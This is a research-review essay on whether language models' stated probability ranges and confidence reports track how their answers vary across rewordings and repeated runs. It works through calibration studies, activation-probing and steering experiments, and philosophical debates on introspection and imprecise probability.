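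The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above every other answer's upper probability. Otherwise, it returns all the answers it can't rule out. In the tournament example, it would choose team A, because A's lower probability of 0.40 is higher than team B's upper probability of 0.30. If B's upper probability were 0.45, it would return both teams. This rule uses both bounds, unlike Yang and colleagues' question-level score.

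On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the background text that came with the questions, it gave a single answer 65% to 71% of the time instead of 87% to 92%.

Manchingal and colleagues also checked the ranges against actual frequencies. They sorted the answers into 30 groups by confidence, and in 24 of them the share of right answers fell inside the range. This is direct evidence that the ranges are roughly correct, which AUROC can't provide. But this evidence covers only calculated ranges. Their width depends partly on how many versions of the model the researchers train, because adding a version can widen a range but never narrow it. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so users of a closed model such as GPT-5 can't apply it, but they could ask for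 ranges in a prompt and run the same frequency check on the replies.

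## Does a reported range match how far the answers move when the prompt changes?

Nobody seems to have directly compared a model's stated ranges with how much its answers vary across paraphrases. The closest research covers single confidence scores, written summaries and repeated runs of one prompt. In the most similar test, low confidence predicted fairly well that a model's answer would change under another version of the task, but the confidence also changed with the version.

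### What a range ought to match

A range can describe how uncertain the world is, how thin the model's evidence is, or how unstable the model's answers are. These often occur together. For example, a model that has almost no information about an election will probably also change its forecast easily. But a model's answers can be stable even when the outcome is very uncertain. It may give 0.5 for heads on a fair coin under every wording, and its 90% interval for the number of heads in 100 tosses may be "42 to 58" every time, which is fairly wide even though the answer never changes.

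Answers can also be stable and wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of errors by DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers that the researchers generated supported the wrong answer. A range that matched how little these answers moved would be misleadingly narrow.

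Theorists who use probability ranges usually want them to represent limited or ambiguous information, as Singh and colleagues do. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) proposes a related standard for language models: the more information is missing, the more uncertain the model should be. The paper measures uncertainty by how much the model's answers vary when a question is repeated, then calculates how much of that variation disappears when the model receives some context. If the variation, measured as entropy, falls from 2 bits to 0.5, the context has removed 75% of it. Because this method infers missing information from variation in the answers, it would not detect missing information if a model repeated the same guess whatever it knew.

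If a range doesn't match how much the answers vary when the prompt changes, that is a fault only if the range was supposed to report that variation. Yang and colleagues ask for the smallest plausible and largest defensible probability, without mentioning other wordings. A request that did mention them might ask for "a range that would contain nine in ten of the probabilities you would give if people put this question in other words".

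Movement across wordings limits the coverage of quantity intervals, even if nobody asked about that movement. Suppose a model gives ten 90% intervals for a city's population, one for each of ten wordings of the same question, and no number lies inside more than six of them. The city has only one population, so at least four of the intervals must be wrong. For each question, coverage can't exceed the largest share of intervals that contain the same number. If that share averages 60% over many questions, a researcher can tell that the model is overprecise without knowing any of the answers. High overlap doesn't show that coverage is good, since ten identical intervals could all miss the true value.

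### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the probability that a certain bill will pass, and puts the question in ten different wordings. These numbers are made up, but they show what a test would have to measure:

- answers to the ten wordings: 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.80
- range the model states when asked: 0.60 to 0.70

Five of the ten answers lie inside the stated range, counting the two on its bounds. The range is too narrow if the request was for one that would contain nine in ten answers, but if the request didn't specify a share, we can't tell from this count whether the range is too narrow.

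The reported range is 0.10 wide, which is 40% of the 0.25 span of the answers. But the span depends on how many wordings the researcher tries, because an extra wording can widen it but never narrow it. If the answers follow a normal distribution, going from ten wordings to twenty would widen the span by about a fifth on average. The standard deviation, about 0.08 here, doesn't tend to grow with the number of wordings.

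The two comparisons detect different errors. A range of 0.20 to 0.45 is exactly as wide as the span of the answers but contains none of them, while a range of 0 to 1 contains them all but is four times as wide as their span.

*Inv-Entropy* (2025) already uses prompts of this kind. Its method estimates uncertainty from ten versions of each question, the original and nine paraphrases by ChatGPT. The researchers compared this method with the model's stated percentage confidence, but they could also have tested whether that confidence predicts how much the answers vary across the ten versions. Such a test would need to avoid the random duplicates that the program added when ChatGPT produced fewer than nine paraphrases, because they can distort a measure of spread.

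### Separating wording from chance

Some of the variation in the ten answers would have appeared if the researcher had sent the same wording ten times. To separate the two, the researcher has to run each wording more than once. Suppose that repeated answers to a single wording of the question about the bill have a standard deviation of 0.05. With one answer per wording:

- total variance = 0.08² = 0.0064
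- variance from chance = 0.05² = 0.0025
- variance from wording = 0.0064 − 0.0025 = 0.0039, a standard deviation of about 0.06

Averaging several answers to each wording divides the variance from chance by the number of answers, but some of it remains.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) developed a correction like the one above for models that choose the better of two texts, so it applies to verdicts instead of numbers. As a check, they labelled identical prompts as if they were different, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two runs per prompt, the uncorrected measure of this effect for a Qwen model was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. In another comparison, the correction reversed which of two models appeared more sensitive to wording.

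They also found that the spread from repeated runs and the spread from changing the prompt can move in opposite directions. The temperature setting controls how random a model's word choices are. When they lowered it from 1 to 0, Qwen's disagreement between repeated runs fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the corrected effect of wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected measure was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it did not show this increase.

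Suppose, for example, that one wording makes a judge choose text A 60% of the time and another makes it choose A 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, the shares become about 88% and 12%. At zero they become 100% and 0%, so each wording gives the same verdict on every run, but the two always disagree.

A range can't match both spreads when they differ this much, so the researcher has to decide which one it should describe. Both kinds of variation affect the answer someone gets when they ask a question once, in their own words.

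### Does the width follow the spread?

To test whether ranges track how far the answers move, a researcher would need a few hundred questions, each with a stated range and answers to several wordings. One question isn't enough, because a model that always gave a range 0.10 wide would look right on some questions by luck. With the full set, the researcher could calculate the correlation between the width of the range and the spread of the answers. A high correlation would mean that the ranges are wider where the answers move more, though they could still all be too narrow.

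Here too, the researcher should compare questions with similar midpoints, because probabilities near 0 or 1 leave little room for a wide range or much movement.

Question difficulty is harder to account for, because hard questions probably produce both wider ranges and less stable answers. A model might have learned from human writing that people hedge about elections but not about chemistry, and might set the widths of its ranges accordingly. Those widths would then correlate with how far its answers move when the prompt changes, even though they weren't based on that movement.

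If the researcher has a measure of difficulty, such as the share of other models that get the question wrong, a *partial correlation* removes its influence:

- partial correlation = (r_ws − r_wd × r_sd) / √((1 − r_wd²)(1 − r_sd²))

Suppose the width of the reported range has a correlation of 0.5 with the spread of answers across prompts, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with question difficulty. The partial correlation between width and spread, controlling for difficulty, is then (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so difficulty accounts for almost all of the original correlation.

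Another control is to compare the widths of one model's ranges with how much a different model's answers move. If GPT-5's widths predict how much Gemini's answers move as well as they predict how much its own do, the widths probably reflect something about the questions.

Statistical controls depend on a good measure of difficulty, and there may not be one. A better test would deliberately increase how much a model's answers vary between prompts and see whether its stated ranges widen. For example, a researcher could pick half of a list of topics at random and train a model so that, on those topics only, an irrelevant phrase in the prompt raises its probabilities by 0.2. If the model then gave wider ranges on those topics in prompts without the phrase, difficulty couldn't explain it, because the two halves would be equally difficult on average. The training examples should contain only single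 probabilities, since otherwise the model could learn the wider ranges directly.

Changing the temperature is an easier way to run this test. If lowering it affects a model's probabilities as it affected Qwen's verdicts, ranges that track sampling spread should narrow, and ranges that track prompt-induced spread should widen. However, temperature also affects how the model picks the digits of its bounds, so a change in width could be a side effect. The prompt also doesn't include the temperature setting, so an unchanged range would be disappointing but not surprising.

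### How much the answers move

The more the answers move, the wider a range must be to describe that movement, and the amount of movement differs a lot between models. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, however, Fezzi (2026) found similar movement across four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. Fezzi asked each model for the probability that cancer trials would run to completion, and ran the same prompt six times for 150 of the trials. The median standard deviation was about 2 percentage points for every model. For most of these forecasts, a range that accurately described the sampling spread would be only a few points wide.

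The median doesn't show that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of the repeated trials. A range of 0 to 100 would contain all of those answers, but it would wrongly suggest that the model sometimes answered 50. A single run wouldn't reveal the jumps, because the model would answer only 0 or 100. Fezzi didn't ask for ranges, and the prompts varied in the information they gave about each trial, not in their wording.

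Rewording a prompt often adds only a little to the variation between runs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 30 open-ended prompts, had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 replies to every version from each of 42 models. The average similarity in meaning was 0.821 between replies to the same prompt and 0.781 between replies to different paraphrases. But similarity in meaning is a poor guide to how far numerical answers move, because "The chance is about 30%" and "The chance is about 60%" are similar sentences.

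*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports how often models' numerical answers differed between paraphrased versions of the same problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, this happened 3.1% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 13.7% for Llama-3 8B. The paraphrases also lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points for all 13 model setups, so some of them may have made the problems harder or changed their meaning. Each problem has one right answer, which should keep a competent model's answers close together, while forecasts and estimates leave more room for answers to vary.

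### Reading the spread from inside the model

To report the spread of its answers in one reply, a model needs some information about that spread before it has given those answers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* gives good evidence that this information exists, at least in one narrow task. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, a series of numbers and had it generate the next number 100 times. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict percentiles of those 100 numbers from the model's internal activations just before it wrote the first digit.

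The training data were about 66,000 artificial series, such as waves and random noise, with values ranging from fractions to thousands. On new series of the same kind, the probe's 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of the model's sampled numbers, its 90% intervals about 91%, and its 95% intervals 95% to 96%. The probe's intervals were wider where the model's samples varied more.

The results were weaker on real data, which included series on births and airline passengers. When a probe was trained on part of every real dataset, its 90% intervals had 88.5% coverage. Coverage fell to 82.1% when the test datasets were new to the probe, and to 67.7% when the probe had trained only on artificial series. The researchers suspect that the huge range of magnitudes in the real data caused much of the weaker performance.

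These figures measure sampling spread, because every series had a single prompt. The study also never asked Llama for a range, so it doesn't show whether the model could have put the same information into words. A follow-up could fairly easily add paraphrases and stated ranges by training a probe on answers to many wordings and comparing its intervals with the ones the model writes.

### Asking a model to describe its own answers

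In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe the spread of their own answers in words. A model asked for the main city of France might reply that it is 75% sure of Paris but that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. This is a good summary if about three-quarters of the model's answers are Paris and the rest are Toulouse or Marseille, regardless of which city is correct.

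Their measure, SelfReflect, works like a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. Collect 50 answers to a question from the model.
2. Take a new answer from the same model and hide one word.
3. Have a second model predict the hidden word after reading the 50 answers, and again after reading only the summary.
4. Compare the two predictions. The closer they are, the more of the same information the summary contains.

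The measure gave a good summary a better score than one that left out some possibilities in 94% of cases, compared with 48% for a more common method, asking a model to grade the summary.

The researchers compared several kinds of summary on 3,000 factual questions. The baseline was the model's ordinary answer, with no mention of uncertainty. These are some of the average scores, in thousandths (lower is better):

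| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Models that had to describe their possible answers in one reply generally did no better than models that ignored the uncertainty, and often did worse. Four models with extra training in reasoning did no better either. But when each of the 20 models was given 20 of its own answers to summarize, its summary scored at least as well as its ordinary answer. So the models could summarize their answers well, but when writing a single reply they didn't have access to the answers they would have given.

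The errors included underconfidence as well as overconfidence. For Qwen2.5 72B, the summary after reasoning listed several possibilities on 36% of questions even though the sampled answers all agreed. The sampled answers disagreed on 46% of questions and agreed on the other 54%. If both figures are shares of all questions, the summary overstated the uncertainty on about two-thirds of the questions where the answers agreed. A range from the same model might be too wide on questions like these.

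This is the most discouraging evidence on whether stated ranges match the spread of answers, but it is indirect. The summaries were text instead of numerical bounds, and the answers all came from one wording of each question. The models were open ones from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, the method that worked resembles Yang and colleagues' pooled ranges, which take their bounds from several replies instead of asking for both bounds in one reply.

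### Five estimates in one reply

Jhang's tests of single and multiple estimates come closer to a numerical range. A model that lists five probabilities with weights has stated a spread, and Jhang also ran some prompts twice, so the two can be compared. The rerun column in this table gives the average change in how far new information moved the model's probability, and both columns are in percentage points:

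| Model | Stated spread (standard deviation) | Change on rerun |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.0 | 5.9 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 |

The models that stated more spread also changed their answers more on reruns, with a correlation of about 0.98. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the seven rows form two clusters, one of three unsteady models with wide spreads and one of four steadier setups with narrow ones. The table also compares models with each other, so it can't show a user which questions a given model answers unsteadily.

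The stated spread was larger than the variation between repeated answers. When gpt-6.1-sol gave a single probability twice, the two answers differed by 2.3 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. The stated spread was 7.6. This isn't a fault, because the model was asked how likely each estimate was to be right, and the prompt didn't mention reruns.

The spread might instead reflect how thin the evidence is. In the five setups with larger models, the stated spread shrank by 10% to 18% after the model learned a relevant fact. The spread was 6% to 11% wider when the same sentence was attributed to an unnamed person ("Someone said that") than when it was stated as fact. We would expect both changes if the spread measured evidence, but they are small, at under 2 points, and Jhang looked for them only after seeing the main results. The probability's position on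 the scale might also contribute, since firm information can push it towards 0 or 100. The two small local models, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, didn't show the pattern.

### Confidence and changes in the task

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether stated uncertainty matches how much answers change with the prompt. Seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model judged the two categories together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same. Each version ran three times.

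Median agreement was 0.91 between runs of the same prompt version and 0.76 between different versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 14% of tweets received different labels in different versions with GPT-5.4, compared with more than 70% with Llama 3.1 8B.

Low confidence helped predict these changes. When one tweet's label changed between prompt versions and another's didn't, the tweet whose label changed had the lower average confidence 68% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and category. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 93% in both categories.

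The stated confidence was also close to the actual rate of agreement with another version, with an average gap of only 5 to 6 points. Surprisingly, the gap was larger, at 7 to 10 points, for agreement with another run of the same version, probably because repeated runs agreed even more often than the models' confidence implied. The gap was 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual human. So these confidence scores matched how often a label stayed the same when the task changed more closely than how often a person agreed with it.

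Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace comparing several versions of a prompt, because the confidence also depends on the version. Showing six tweets at once lowered average confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points, and all seven models became less confident. This could be appropriate if labels are less reliable in batches, but researchers who discarded every label below 80% confidence would keep different tweets depending on which version they used. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

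Difficulty could explain much of the success, since a borderline tweet should get low confidence and its label should also change easily. Reiter and colleagues could check this with existing data, because people had already given the same tweets 44,900 ratings, about 15 per tweet. If a model's confidence predicted its label changes no better than disagreement among those people did, the confidence would probably just reflect how borderline the tweets were. The study also used single confidence scores and kept the wording fixed, so it doesn't directly test ranges or paraphrases.

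### How stable are the bounds?

The bounds can also move with the prompt, and direct evidence of how much rewording moves them also seems to be missing. Bahaj and colleagues found that intervals shifted between runs of the same prompt, as the perception-tunnel theory predicts, but they didn't paraphrase the questions.

Studies of single confidence scores offer a rough guide to how ranges might behave. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence changed more when they reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the instruction to answer (averages of 0.913 and 0.986, where 1 means no change). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* held each answer fixed and found that equivalent requests for confidence moved the score by at least 0.2 for 4% to 9% of answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tried a second phrasing on five models,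 and results shifted by less than 0.10 for four of them. Most confidence scores are therefore fairly stable, but a minority move a lot. A shift of 0.1 would be a minor problem for a single probability, but it would be as large as the entire range from 0.60 to 0.70.

Changes in format can affect width much more. Jhang asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini for five estimates, with and without weights. Leaving out the weights reduced the average stated spread from 15.2 to 6.6 points for GPT-4o mini and from 22.3 to 7.9 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both spreads were compared with the same set of answers to a prompt for a single probability, so at most one of each model's two spreads can match how much those answers move.

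A researcher could measure how stable the bounds are by asking for a range in each of the ten wordings and comparing how much the width varies within a question to how much it varies between questions. Suppose typical widths differ between questions with a standard deviation of 0.08, and rewording a question changes its width with a standard deviation of 0.06. Differences between questions then account for 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.0036), or 64%, of the variance in width.

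This share limits how well the widths can predict the movement of the answers. Even if each question's typical width tracked that movement perfectly, widths from one wording would correlate with it at only about 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Averaging the widths from ten wordings would raise the limit to about 0.97. A study that used one range per question could therefore find a weak correlation because the widths were noisy, even if they were related to the movement. Averaging would help a researcher distinguish noise from the lack of a relationship, but a user who asks once would still get a noisy width.

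## Is a reported range evidence of a state in the model, or only more text?

A range is text, but it can also carry information about the model that wrote it if the model's uncertainty helped set the width. Researchers have altered the internal activity of open models and shown that a state inside them affects the single confidence scores they report. Nobody seems to have done the same for ranges.

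### The case for "only text"

A language model learns from text how people write ranges. People write "10 to 20 million" more often than "11.3 to 18.9 million", and they often put the bounds a fixed percentage on either side of a best guess. A model that has learned these habits can write believable ranges without any estimate of its own uncertainty.

Suppose a model always goes 10% above and below its estimate. It gives 18,000 to 22,000 for a town of about 20,000 people and 18 to 22 million for a country of about 20 million. Errors also tend to be larger for larger numbers, so the widths would predict the size of the errors even though the rule ignores what the model knows. A model that hedges on the subjects where human writers hedge could also give wider ranges on harder questions.

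Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that if you ask a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text", because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often those people are right. All three are affiliated with a company, and their paper promotes a rival kind of model, but their argument can be judged separately from that. Their main evidence is that stated confidence is badly calibrated. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a badly calibrated report can still depend on a state in the model, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still responds to the temperature.

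Some small models state almost the same confidence every time, which makes their reports weak evidence of a state in the model. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Round numbers

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured one such habit in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, they gave the models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US life tables.

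The six chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, and the five reasoning models did so in 61.1%. About 20% of whole percentages are multiples of 5, so a model that didn't favour round numbers would give them about that often. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 18%, was near that rate.

Rounding loses little information about a single probability. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its answers, yet its calibration error was only 4 percentage points. A bigger problem was that stated confidence changed too little when the task became easier. When the permitted error increased from 1 year to 20 years, average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

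The reasoning models' confidence still had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. A fixed habit couldn't produce a correlation that high. But the prompt states the permitted error, so a model could work out most of the answer from the question without using any internal state.

These results concern single numbers, but they carry over to ranges if models write each bound the way they write a single percentage. Rounding would then distort the width of a range more than it distorts a single probability. If both bounds are rounded to the nearest 0.05, a range of 0.60 to 0.70 could have had an unrounded width of anything from 0.05 to 0.15. Rounding that moves a single probability by at most 0.025 can therefore hide a threefold difference in width. Researchers with existing ranges could check for this rounding by counting how many bounds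 are multiples of 0.05.

### A model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the study in which confidence in four mutually exclusive options totalled as much as 315%, provides more evidence for the deflationary view. Six open models reported higher confidence in the same answer when it appeared in their own message instead of the user's. The average increase was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, and GPT-5.2's increase was 8 to 22 points. The question and answer were the same, so the extra confidence seems to reflect a convention that speakers stand by what they have said.

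Totals above 100% could have a more charitable explanation. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, the fact that it chose an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. Suppose four separate prompts each attribute a different answer to the model, A, B, C or D. At least three of the prompts would be misleading, but the model could still reasonably give each answer 80%, for a total of 320%. This explains less well why the totals also exceeded 100% when the answers came from a user.

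The effect would extend to quantity intervals only if a model wrote a narrower interval around its own best guess than around the same guess from a user. With probability ranges, higher confidence in an answer might raise both bounds without changing the width, so an experiment on ranges would need to report position and width separately.

### Text that carries information

A patient who rates a pain as six out of ten learned the scale from other people and probably prefers whole numbers. The doctor still learns something, because the patient would have given a different number if the pain had been much worse. In the same way, conventions could shape how a model writes a range while its uncertainty affects how wide the range is. What matters is the cause of the width, and four criteria help to identify it:

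- **Intervention:** the width changes when a researcher changes the model's internal uncertainty and leaves the prompt alone.
- **Coherence:** ranges for related questions fit together.
- **Stability:** the width stays about the same when only irrelevant wording changes.
- **Choice:** the model acts differently when its range is wide, for example by declining to answer.

Intervention is the most important test, because a fixed rule can pass the tests of coherence and stability. A model that always puts its bounds 0.1 either side of its best guess might give 0.3 to 0.5 for rain and 0.5 to 0.7 for no rain. These ranges are coherent, and their width would stay the same however the question was paraphrased.

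### Changing the state inside the model

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, intervened on single confidence ratings. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, trivia questions with its own answers and had it choose a confidence class for each answer. They looked at the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes each token) at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the request for confidence.

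The researchers then copied the activations from a low-confidence question into the same position in a high-confidence question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between two questions with similar confidence did not shift it, and neither did copying at the next token.

The rating therefore depends on a state that forms before the model is asked for a rating. That state also contains information beyond the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The activations explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%.

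This shows that an internal state lies behind the report, but not that the state is a good measure of uncertainty. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two probes on the activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted its stated confidence. Both worked, but they relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

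The confidence direction affected what the models wrote. Pushing Llama's activations along it moved average stated confidence on maths problems from 18% to 86%. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the directions for confidence and accuracy were partly opposed (similarity −0.63).

A similarity near zero doesn't prove that the two signals are unrelated. Activations vary together, so two probes with perpendicular directions can still make correlated predictions. But the result is a reason for caution about ranges too, since a range's width could have an internal cause and still be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

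The probing study of Llama-2 predicted the spread of the model's numbers from its activations. A researcher could alter those activations and see whether the stated interval widens. It might not, because a signal that a probe can read may have no effect on the model's output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's activations represent the entropy of its next-token probabilities, but that altering this representation barely changed the entropy.

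The researcher would also have to decide which internal uncertainty the range should reflect. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three estimates of reasoning models' internal confidence with how decisively the models write. The match was moderate overall and depended strongly on which estimate was used.

### Coherence, stability and choice

Researchers have tested the coherence of quantity intervals more thoroughly than that of probability ranges. GPT-4o-mini's quantity intervals failed to nest. For probability ranges, Yang and colleagues' program screened out some incoherent replies. A simple check for probability ranges would be to ask about an event and its opposite in separate sessions. A model that gives 0.2 to 0.5 for an election should give 0.5 to 0.8 for no election.

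The stability of reported ranges is largely untested. Bahaj and colleagues moved the intervals with misleading hints, but many of those hints pointed towards the right answer, so they weren't irrelevant.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested whether a model's confidence plays a role in its choices, using single confidence scores rather than ranges. GPT-4o answered 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, then received them again with an option to abstain, which it took 56.6% of the time. The confidence it stated in a separate prompt helped predict which questions it declined, even after controlling for its token probabilities. Its reports and its choices therefore seem to share a cause that token probabilities don't fully capture.

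In the study, pushing Gemma's activations from low to high confidence cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. This drop is less informative than its size suggests, because the study defined the high-confidence direction by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. A push in that direction should therefore reduce abstention almost by definition.

The researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the wording of this instruction also mattered a great deal. With the prompt they used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

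The closest evidence for ranges is that models' choices usually matched the answer with the highest lower probability, but this concerns the lower bound, not the width. A researcher could test the width by offering a model practice tosses of a coin for a small fee. If widths reflect ignorance, the model should buy the tosses more often when its range for heads is wide than when it is narrow, even if both ranges have a midpoint of 0.5.

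### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

Even if an internal state causes the width of the range, another model might judge the first model's uncertainty just as well from the question alone. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own mind that is unavailable to other people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour.

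Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed that a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Their definition doesn't require the model to have privileged access to that state. In their example, a model writes a sentence and then correctly infers from it whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

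Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. A patient can accurately report a fever by reading a thermometer, but so can anyone else in the room. They require introspection to use a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They then asked four models to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

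A model might have better access to whether it knows an answer than to its temperature, which is an obscure setting. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen and a Llama model to predict which answers were right, both their own and each other's. Each model predicted the other's correctness about as well as the other predicted its own, which suggests that they have little private knowledge of whether their answers are right.

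Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's state is a good guide to the other's success. To avoid this problem in such comparisons, they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe of a model's own activations beat a probe of the other model's by about 5%, but in mathematics it had no advantage.

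This comparison may exaggerate the advantage. A probe of the other model partly detects whether that model answers correctly, which always gives the wrong prediction on these questions. The probes also read the activations directly, so the result doesn't show that a model can report this information.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested self-reports by asking models to predict, without visible reasoning, their own behaviour, such as the fifth word of a reply or their choice in a moral dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

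The dilemma task tests nearly the same ability a model would need to give a range for its own answers. A model had to predict, before reasoning, how its choices would split between two actions over ten runs with reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. But the measure heavily penalizes confident errors, so the predictions might have scored better just because they were less extreme.

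Experiments that inject concepts into a model provide another kind of evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable.

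Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models might have detected only that something was odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injection on these trials too. Even with a separate option for manipulation by the prompt, these models couldn't distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the Claude models.

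They also set a higher standard, which requires a model to represent its own state as a state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would not meet it. A range doesn't have to meet this standard to be informative. If an equally simple mechanism widened a model's ranges when its knowledge was poor, readers would still learn something from the width.

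*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. That seems right, and much of the evidence comes from models much less capable than today's best.

A range can be useful even if the model has no privileged access to its own state. People can give a range for an election result by thinking about polls and candidates, without examining their own minds, and a model could do much the same. The width would then reflect how hard the question looks, and another model's range would be nearly as useful. Privileged access matters when a user wants to know whether a particular model has learned a fact or is guessing. To test for it, a researcher could take factual questions that only one of two models gets right and check whether each model's widths predict its own errors better than the other model's widths do.

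### Are two exact bounds too precise?

Many defenders of probability ranges doubt that anyone's *credence*, or degree of belief, is exactly 0.43, but a range of 0.31 to 0.56 has two exact bounds. Evidence too thin to settle one number seems unlikely to settle two. Putting a range around each bound would create four exact numbers, and the process could go on forever.

One reply is that the bounds are a simplified model of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this to physics, where a calculation of a cannonball's path can ignore the Moon's gravity, while a model of the tides has to include it but can leave out Venus. Likewise, a single probability is enough for some purposes, and a range is worth using when the difference between ignorance and indifference matters. Adding another layer of complexity would usually bring more difficulty than insight.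 The entry concedes that this reply is less useful to anyone who wants a complete account of what beliefs really are.

Another reply is that the bounds are themselves vague. Susanna Rinard, in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* (2017), accepts that exact endpoints misdescribe people's beliefs. A similar problem arises with heaps of sand, where no exact number of grains makes a heap and no exact number marks where the unclear cases begin. Likewise, 0.45 may clearly belong in someone's range and 0.9 clearly not, with no sharp boundary between them. Rinard concludes that sometimes no description of a belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

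A language model gives exact digits because the prompt asks for two numbers, but it could have written other numbers, each with some probability. It might give an upper bound of 0.50 on 60% of runs, 0.55 on 25% and 0.60 on 15%. This variation could come from a random choice among round numbers, so it isn't the vagueness that Rinard describes. But it does limit the precision of a reported range in practice. If a model's upper bound often moves by 0.05 between runs, a difference of 0.02 between two single replies means very little.
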